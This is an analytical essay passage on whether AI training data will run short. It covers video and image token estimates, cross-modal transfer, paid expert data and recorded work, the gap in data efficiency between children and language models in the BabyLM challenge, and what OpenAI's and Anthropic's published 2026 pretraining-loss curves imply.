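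By one estimate, the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, or 440 trillion tokens in all. The web has about 500 trillion tokens of unfiltered text, so adding the images and video would nearly double the supply of training data. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, that would delay running out by about nine months.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, at 30 tokens per image or second of video. Their video figure looks too low. Users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which over ten years comes to 9.5 trillion seconds, or 280 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. YouTube accounts for about 7 per cent of internet traffic, and scaling up by that share gives roughly 4,000 trillion tokens for all video. With the corrected figure, images and video together would postpone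 the shortage by about 2.6 years instead of 1.6, if every visual token were as useful as a text token.

The research firm Omdia estimated that YouTube held 29 billion videos and 280,000 years of footage at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). That is 8.8 trillion seconds. Epoch AI used an earlier estimate of 14 billion videos averaging about ten minutes, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. The number of videos has apparently doubled while total footage has hardly changed. This may be partly because different researchers made the two estimates, but short clips also now make up over 90 per cent of new uploads, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

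The number of tokens in this footage depends almost entirely on how finely a developer divides it. Google's Gemini models sample one frame a second by default, which takes about 100 tokens a second at low resolution and 300 at high resolution, including sound, according to Google's *Video understanding*. By contrast, Nvidia trained its first Cosmos models, which predict video, on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of footage, as Liu reported in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available*. That is 125,000 tokens for each second of footage.

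| Way of counting | Tokens per second | YouTube's footage (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lowest | 2 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, central | 22 | 190 |
| Google, low resolution | 100 | 880 |
| Google, high resolution | 300 | 2,650 |
| Nvidia's first Cosmos models | 125,000 | 1,100,000 |

Dividing video into more tokens doesn't add information. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a model can predict most of the extra tokens from earlier ones. Genetic data has the same problem. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that astronomy and genomics hold about a million trillion raw tokens. But Epoch AI expects the biological part to shrink to tens of trillions once duplicates are removed, because people's genomes are almost the same.

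Counting only speech gives a more conservative estimate. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or two to four tokens a second. Even if someone were talking in every second of YouTube's footage, the transcripts would contain only 20 to 30 trillion tokens, about as many as one current training set.

Most developers also can't freely collect this footage. Google owns YouTube, and *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which it attributes partly to companies scraping videos to train AI. New video, however, is easy to produce. If all of the about 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 recorded continuously for a year, they would produce 25,000 times as much footage as YouTube holds.

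### What pictures teach a language model

Transfer is what happens when training on one kind of data improves performance on another. Its value for the data shortage can be written as an exchange rate:

effective text = T + kV

Epoch AI's central estimate is 440 trillion visual tokens. If each could replace one text token, they would be worth 440 trillion tokens of text. If each could replace 0.01 text tokens, they would be worth 4.4 trillion, which is less than two weeks of growth in demand.

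Recent experiments suggest that k is close to zero for still images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched training runs with and without the visual content. Both had nearly the same scaling law for text and, at every model size, nearly the same average score on 15 text benchmarks. The models trained with images did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning, but since the averages barely differed, those gains must have been small or offset by losses in knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning.

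*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports experiments on how developers should divide additional computing power between a larger model and more training data. For language, the best split stayed in a similar range across different mixtures of text and other data. Adding images therefore doesn't seem to slow the growth of a language model's need for data by much.

Transfer from language to vision is stronger than transfer from vision to language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), models were trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. With more text, the models improved on every measure of visual understanding and generated pictures that better matched their descriptions. Models given more text also trained for longer overall, which may explain part of the gain. Learning to generate pictures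 had no clear effect on the models' other abilities. One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that text describes objects and their relations compactly, while few pictures contain an abstract argument.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) is more favourable to mixing. It found that visual and language data complement each other and together improve performance on later tasks, but also that vision needs much more data than language. A good deal of the extra footage would therefore go into learning to process images. Speech may transfer better, since it is already language. Epoch AI cited experiments in which models trained on speech and text beat models trained on either alone, but considered research on transfer too scarce for a firm conclusion.

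An automated researcher has to read graphs and operate software through a screen, and both require vision. Training on images and video can therefore remove particular weaknesses even if it can't replace the missing text.

### Models that predict video

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. Nvidia's Cosmos models, for example, take text, images or video and generate what could happen next. Liu writes that developers can use world models to generate rare situations for training a self-driving car, to test a robot's control program before the robot touches anything, or to let the program try possible actions in simulation and choose the best. According to *Beyond Language Modeling*, some of the ability to predict how a scene will change also emerges from general training on text, images and video.

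If such simulations were accurate, robots could practise millions of times at little cost, as AlphaZero did with board games. But AlphaZero had the exact rules, while a video model has to infer how objects behave from footage. If it underestimates how slippery a wet plate is, a robot that practises in the simulation will learn to grip wet plates too loosely. The simulations are also short. The model described in NVIDIA's 2025 paper *World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* generates up to 30 seconds at a time, which is long enough to pick up a cup but not to cook a meal.

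Ordinary video also leaves out much of what a robot needs to know, such as how hard a hand pushed to turn a valve. Nvidia therefore included action data from people and robots when it trained Cosmos 3, released in June 2026. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) lists nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, sound and text, totaling 20 trillion tokens. That is 1/450 as many tokens as Nvidia reported for the first Cosmos models, but token counts are a poor measure of how much footage each model was trained on.

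Robots produce action data slowly. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need 2.7 years to record 20 million hours, the amount of footage collected for the first Cosmos models. A company can shorten the wait by building more robots or by recording people instead, but a human hand moves differently from a robot's gripper.

### Paying for expertise

The web contains many finished spreadsheets but few records of the decisions people made while building them. AI companies now pay experts to supply such records. Davidson's Forethought essay mentions OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Companies that supply training data have also moved from low-paid online workers towards people with professional credentials.

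In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will Depue put spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year. He predicted that AI companies would spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compared data suppliers' 2024 revenues with AI companies' computing costs. It concluded that human data for post-training, the stages after pretraining, probably cost more than the additional computing power needed to train on it.

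At $100 an hour, $7 billion pays for 70 million hours of expert work. If the experts typed without pause at 40 words a minute, they would produce about 0.2 trillion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a current training set. Such spending makes sense only if a token written by an expert is worth far more than one from the web.

Depue argues that many procedures and much practical know-how exist only inside organisations or in people's heads. He expects models to become as good at accounting and many medical and legal tasks as they are at programming once they have equally good data. He therefore proposes a collection effort on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. It would start with a census of missing data, and would also persuade companies to stop deleting their records.

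His main evidence is that OpenAI leads in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity, which he attributes largely to focused data collection. This is suggestive, but the two companies also differ in their training methods and how they use their computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, is less optimistic. It argues that both expert-made data and user feedback bring only small improvements, at high cost and on a limited scale.

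Private records are a cheaper source than new demonstrations. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites an estimate that AI models use less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data, with most of the rest in company databases, behind logins or in specialised collections. The opportunity is smaller than that percentage implies, because stored data includes backups, machine logs and repetitive footage. Still, a company's emails, drafts and revision histories show how people do their work.

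### Learning from users

Deployed models generate another kind of record. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day, or nearly 50 trillion tokens a year. That is more than the largest training set in the earlier table, but it is the models' own output. Users add new information by what they do next, such as correcting an answer, running the code or giving up. If users wrote one word for every ten from the model, they would produce about 5 trillion tokens a year.

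These records cover the tasks people actually bring to a model, including those it fails at. They are noisy, because a user may accept a wrong answer or leave for a reason unrelated to the answer. The most valuable conversations are often the hardest to obtain, because AI companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

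To show how quickly people could record the skills used in ordinary jobs, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras for four months. That would capture 4,000 months, or 333 years, of experience per job. At 170 working hours a month, it comes to 680,000 hours of footage, or about 0.24 trillion tokens at Google's rate of 100 tokens a second. A thousand jobs would need a million volunteers and yield 240 trillion tokens, not far below the effective stock of public text.

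The example assumes that AI can learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs. Current methods can't, and Davidson expects AI researchers to invent better ones first. He says the four-month figure applies only if the whole world works together to collect the data quickly. Workers would have to help train systems that could replace them, and cameras would record customers, patients and colleagues who had not volunteered. Davidson accepts that the law may delay some uses of customer data, but doubts this would be a major obstacle.

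Company secrets are a harder problem, because a manufacturer would lose its advantage if its data trained a model that competitors could also use. Davidson suggests that an AI company could pay the manufacturer more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy. Or the AI company could train a separate model that only the manufacturer may use. This protects the secret but slows learning, because the AI company can't pool data from many firms. Either deal could fail if owners held out for more money or didn't trust the AI company to keep its promises.

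In three hundred years of recordings, an event that a worker sees once in ten years would appear about 30 times, which is an advantage over learning from one person. But no single recording would be long enough to show a two-year project from start to finish, and recordings from January to April would miss whatever happens only in October. Recordings also show what people do more reliably than why they do it. Davidson notes that to learn skills specific to one position, an AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice does.

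More volunteers can shorten only part of the wait for new recordings. Four thousand people could record 333 years of work in one month, but none of them would finish a three-month task in that time. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as today, it would make 40 months of progress at the present pace during a four-month recording campaign. AI systems would therefore improve more slowly at work that depends on new recordings of people than at work they can practise on computers.

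AI companies can more easily record work in their own field. A company with 1,000 researchers could record 333 person-years of AI research in four months without needing another firm's confidential information. But the recordings would show current methods, and would become less useful as AI systems replaced those methods with their own.

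## Why people need far less language than models do

Davidson's idea of teaching AI a job from 300 years of recordings depends on the AI learning from about as little data as a person would need. In language, current models are far from doing so. Children speak fluently after hearing tens of millions of words, while developers train models on tens of trillions.

### The size of the gap

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely, partly because some children hear ten times as much as others. The figures below come from Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*; *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021); *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026); and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The last column compares them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, or about 25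 trillion words.

| Age | Words heard so far (millions) | Source | Model's training words per word heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 30–40 | Frank | at least 600,000 |
| 4 | about 19 | *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* | 1.3 million |
| 5 | 6–60 | *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* | 400,000 to 4 million |
| 12 | 24–84 | *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* | 300,000 to 1 million |

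The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train models on no more language than a child hears. Its organisers round the amount a child has heard by age 12 up to 100 million words. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 110,000 times that much text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 250,000 times. For Chinchilla, in 2022, the ratio was only about 10,000. The ratio has grown because developers use more text, which doesn't mean their methods have become less efficient.

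An educated adult is a better comparison for a model that does skilled work. Someone who hears 13,000 words a day and, from age ten, reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute will have taken in about 500 million words by age 40. The model is still trained on 50,000 times as many.

### What children have besides words

Word counts leave out most of a child's experience. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 63 million waking seconds in four years. Google's Gemini models use 100 to 300 tokens for each second of video, which would make those four years 6 to 19 billion tokens, at least 1,700 times fewer than the model's 33 trillion. Nvidia's first Cosmos models use 125,000 tokens a second, which would make them 8 trillion tokens and close most of the gap. But most of those extra tokens are redundant, and children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight alone can't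 explain how people learn language from so few words.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking time. The network learned to match video frames with the words people were saying at the time. Asked to pick which of four pictures showed a named object, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* extended the work to three children and found that networks of several designs could learn such matches from each child's recordings.

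Networks can also learn from words alone. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) describes models, each trained on speech to one child, that learned to group words by grammatical role and meaning. A general learning method can therefore pick up the beginnings of language from very little data, though naming a few familiar objects takes much less skill than holding a conversation.

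Children also learn from people who respond to them. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* describes a theory that children learn faster because they take an active part and their growing social and physical skills keep changing what they can learn. In 2025, BabyLM tried a rough equivalent by letting a larger model give feedback to the one in training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry using such feedback scored 54.4 on language tasks, while the best model that only read text scored 63.0. A language model that marks stories is a poor substitute for a parent, so this result is weak evidence about how much children gain from interacting with people.

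Unlike models, children also choose what to look at and ask about. BabyLM entrants have often tried to imitate a child's progress by putting simple text before complex text, with no consistent benefit. Giving a model more practice on what it gets wrong works better. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program more often hid the words that the model had trouble predicting.

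Frank's study suggests that children also become better at learning. He used parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age t as

odds ∝ t^κ

If κ is 1, each new stretch of experience adds as much as the one before. Frank's estimates of κ for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at two years is 72 per cent when κ is 11, but only 13 per cent when κ is 1.

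Frank then trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' values of κ clustered around 1. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, which could explain part of the difference. They also use words and grammar they already know to work out new words. The parents reported what children said, so some of the acceleration may come from better speech rather than faster learning.

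### What evolution supplies

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a child doesn't start from random parameters as a model does. But the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes for the whole body. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up more than 4,000 times as much.

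The genome therefore can't record the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, let alone a large body of facts. It can specify a way of learning, a rough wiring plan and some early interests, such as faces and voices. Sutskever noted in his interview with Patel that people also learn mathematics and programming well, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He suspects that humans have a better general way of learning.

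The size limit doesn't show that this way of learning is simple, however. A few hundred lines of code define the basic structure of a language model, and 750 megabytes could hold a far more complicated design. Even a short design can take a very long search to find, and evolution's search involved an enormous number of animals.

Many linguists think that evolution supplied knowledge of grammar in particular. To turn "The boy who is tall can swim" into a question, English speakers move the second auxiliary verb: "Can the boy who is tall swim?" A child who learned to move the first one would say "Is the boy who tall can swim?", but children hardly ever make this mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children and found that they tended to follow rules based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. This fits the idea that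 grammar is inborn, but children may instead have a better general learning method that researchers have yet to find.

### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM provides the most direct comparison between models and people, because it removes most of the difference in how much language they learn from. Since 2023 it has had one track limited to 10 million words and another limited to 100 million. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles.

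One of its main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, collected scores from several years:

| Learner | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
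| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73% |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, best entry of 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, best entry of 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, best entry of 2024 | 100 million | 86% |
| One adult | – | about 90% |
| Combined judgement of several adults | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Its score slightly overstates how closely it matches a child's learning, because a third of its training text came from the synthetic collection Cosmopedia. The rules also allowed unlimited passes over the text until 2025, when the organisers capped them at ten.

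Children have roughly adult grammar by five, after about 50 million words. Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65 per cent of these right, and it was hardly better than chance at forming questions, even with more text. Bazin and colleagues also found that replacing Wikipedia with speech to children made no consistent difference, which suggests that models and children learn in different ways.

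Progress has been slow since 2024. In the 2025 round, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT on language tasks, even though the organisers had retrained it under the stricter rules. Redesigning the network can still help. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) ran the same layer 16 times instead of using separate layers, which gives the model more computation per word without adding parameters that could overfit. The model's average score over three tests rose from 45.1 to 46.2.

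In September 2026 a model developed by Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system from Zhejiang University, topped the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system read the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments. It added short restatements of passages, used the words this saved for more material, and later hid nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in the text. The model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best rival. AI systems can therefore already compete with people at research on data efficiency, but the advance was small. The leading models scored between 36 and 41 per cent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5.

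### Breadth of knowledge

Comparing a frontier model with one child is also unfair because the model learns dozens of languages, programming, medicine, law and much else. Suppose it covers 10,000 specialisms, and a person needs 100 million words to learn each. People would then need a trillion words to learn them all, and the model's 25 trillion would be only 25 times as many. This estimate is generous to the model because specialists share most of their vocabulary and general knowledge, which the trillion words count repeatedly.

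Results from BabyLM support part of this explanation. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions, but much worse on tests of understanding. Models therefore seem to use most of the extra text to learn things other than basic grammar. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because small models have little breadth and still fall short of young children. Charpentier and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation.

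### Training from scratch and learning from a prompt

Nobody has a reliable long-run measure of the data efficiency of large models. Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, says it is unclear how much this efficiency has improved. Developers have changed model size, data quality and training methods at the same time, and they usually measure improvements by how much computing power they save rather than how much data.

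On BLiMP, ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million, so better methods cut the data needed for this test by more than a factor of ten. From 2023 to 2024, however, the gain on BLiMP was one percentage point. Frontier models also kept improving after disclosed training sets stopped growing, but reinforcement learning and better data may account for most of that improvement. Even if data efficiency doubled every year, closing a 250,000-fold gap would take about 18 years.

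Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples or a set of instructions in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who studied the same material. Later research on similar models found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences, not the grammar explanations.

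Models need a great deal of training before they can learn from prompts. BabyLM's organisers found that their models were too small in scale to do so, and they cite evidence that the necessary circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Pretraining may therefore correspond to both evolution and childhood. If so, the right comparison is between an adult starting a new job and a trained model reading the manual, and the gap in how much language they need is far smaller.

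A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the prompt ends, and a prompt can hold only a limited amount of experience. Davidson expects this kind of learning to improve greatly once AI does the research. He thinks the improvement would probably require models to store what they learn as internal states instead of words, so that they could build up new concepts as they work.

### What the brain proves

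Sceptics see the gap as a sign that present methods lack something basic. Sutskever agrees on this point, and told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. The argument that progress will therefore be slow also assumes that extra data and computing power can't make up for this weakness in the work that matters, and that nobody will soon find what is missing. OpenAI's proofs are evidence against the first assumption in mathematics, but the assumption is more plausible for research judgement.

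Others take the brain as proof that much better algorithms exist. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have not yet found. In a 2025 essay he guessed that once a program based on such a method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Davidson also calls humans a "proof-of-concept", but he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match their efficiency. He sees synthetic data, learning from prompts and entirely new methods as other ways to reach it.

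This argument works only if most of the brain's advantage comes from how it learns, rather than from a body, caregivers or inborn knowledge that would be hard to reproduce, and if that way of learning can run on computers at a reasonable cost. The size of the genome and people's ability to learn recent subjects such as programming make the first condition fairly plausible. Neither shows how long the search for such a method will take. Engineers have spent more than 70 years trying to build a fusion power plant, even though the Sun shows that fusion works.

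A sudden end to the shortage would also require one discovery to provide most of the gain. If the brain's advantage comes from many separate features, each worth a factor of five, closing a 250,000-fold gap would take about eight discoveries whose effects multiply. But AI would not have to match people to relieve the shortage. After a thousandfold improvement, models would still need 250 times as much text as a person, but the improvement would cover ten years of growth in demand if demand doubled every year.

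AI systems would have a large advantage in the search because small experiments are quick. Gülbahar and colleagues note that a competitive model for the 10-million-word track takes only minutes to train on a single graphics processor. But developers would still have to confirm promising methods in much larger runs. Qiushi Engine found that the ranking of methods could reverse even within a single small training run.

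## What measured pretraining loss says about a data limit

If developers had already run short of useful text, each new model should predict unseen text hardly any better than the last. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in late 2026 that allow a partial test of this. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years, then fell sharply in 2026. This is hard to explain if a shortage had already stopped progress in pretraining.

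The loss figures can't rule out a future shortage. Villalobos and colleagues forecast a median date of 2028 for using up public text, which is consistent with loss continuing to fall through 2026. A flat curve wouldn't prove a shortage either, since a company's loss also stalls if its large training runs fail or it stops building bigger models.

### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The company had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of code from its private codebase. Members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, considered this codebase their best test because they knew it wasn't on the web. A model that had memorised its test text would score well without having learned anything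 general.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing its major results in mathematics. At losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76, a model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

Most of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which had a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss, so the first part of the 2026 decline only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

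METR fitted two straight lines to the loss data, with a break in February 2026, and left out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of between four and ten.

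Even the slower line overstates how fast loss fell during the plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.008 between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o3 (April 2025), or about 0.004 a year.

Steady growth in compute would not produce such a break. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a fivefold increase in compute every year shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by about a quarter annually, so the loss should fall by less each year.

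### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December 2026 with his company's curve, which runs from the first Claude model to Anthropic's most capable internal one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he supported sharing such data but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for limits on AI development. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. The contrast is partly due to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

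The two curves do not show which company's models predict text better. Each company uses its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. The companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 900, two models that give the whole file exactly the same probability will have different average losses, such as 0.90 and 1.00. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes can be compared, and only roughly, because a 10 per cent improvement is a fall of 0.09 on the first scale and 0.10 on the second.

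### Possible measurement errors

A changed tokenizer may also have distorted OpenAI's own curve. With GPT-4o, the company adopted a tokenizer that has about twice as many distinct tokens and so usually needs fewer of them for the same text. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse on the curve than they were. Some of the apparent plateau would then come from the tokenizer, and the break in 2026 would be less sharp. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain the later fall.

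The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, so a few files in a style that newer models know well could noticeably lower the average loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the curve, but outsiders can't check without the test set.

The test set also consists entirely of code, so loss on prose could have levelled off without affecting the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the curve as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, and mentions the share of code in the training data as one possible source of gains. If OpenAI trained later models on a larger share of code, those models would predict its codebase better even if they were no better at predicting a novel or a legal judgment. Human-written code is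 also easier to replace than most other human writing, because a computer can check generated code. Still, progress on code matters for recursive improvement even if prose runs short.

### Explanations for the fall in 2026

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says it was widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. The next large model followed five or six months later. Outsiders estimate that such training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale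 up at least once more. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have discussed it as the default explanation.

Larger training runs alone would probably not have been enough. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI raises a GPT model's number by one for each hundredfold increase in scale, so an increase of half a number means about tenfold. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, that increase lowered loss by 0.034. Even if every further tenfold increase lowered loss by the same amount, getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take about 2,600 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used.

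That calculation is sensitive to the tokenizer. If the newer one produces 5 per cent fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the tenfold increase lowered the loss by about 0.078, and 26 times GPT-4.5's compute might be enough. But returns to scale normally diminish, so the compute required would be higher in either case.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that much of the improvement came from better methods or data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, a fifth of Grok 4's total. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, well within the supply of human text. However, developers who heavily overtrain their models could still be near the limit, because at 600 tokens per parameter the same run would use 100 trillion tokens.

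In small experiments, better data has contributed more to progress than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from those years, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of progress in data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while progress in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, which suggests that together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

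The 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets drew on much more of the web, and some used a model to select the pages most likely to improve training. Patel and Han caution that such selection may help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from messy text. They also point out that better recipes made it possible to train large models, a benefit their small runs could not measure.

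Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. If synthetic data adds little, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, because people are not writing another internet's worth of text and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. They have no particular reason to think that synthetic data has failed, but the loss curves don't show how much it contributed.

AI help with research is a less likely cause of the break. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI data showing that its researchers' use of AI coding tools rose about 900 per cent after July 2026, months after the break. The number of experiments per researcher barely rose. AI may have contributed more to later improvements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at the company to AI.

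These explanations have different implications for a data limit:

| Cause of the fall | Does it count against a data limit? |
|---|---|
| Scaling resumed after failed runs | Yes for 2023 to 2025, since something else had caused the plateau, but not for later years |
| Accumulated research | Yes, if the new methods learn more from each token, though the gain may not recur |
| Larger models | Very little, since a larger model can lower loss for a while on the same text |
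| Better selection of human text | Only for now, since developers eventually run out of improvements to make |
| Synthetic data | Yes, if it replaced human text and did not merely supplement it |
| AI help with research | Yes, if AI found ways to use less data |
| Measurement error | No |

Several of these causes probably acted together. The first three fit the public evidence best, but they leave open what happens once training has used all the good human text.

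### Capability rose while loss stood still

The plateau in OpenAI's loss coincided with rapid progress in what its models could do. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Faisal and oaoage give these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
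|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o but has almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. o3 can also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, whereas in the loss test it must predict each token immediately. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

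Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. A stall in pretraining therefore did not stop AI progress, but the evidence that reinforcement learning made up for it comes mainly from subjects where answers can be checked reliably.

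The timing also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The delay could simply mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

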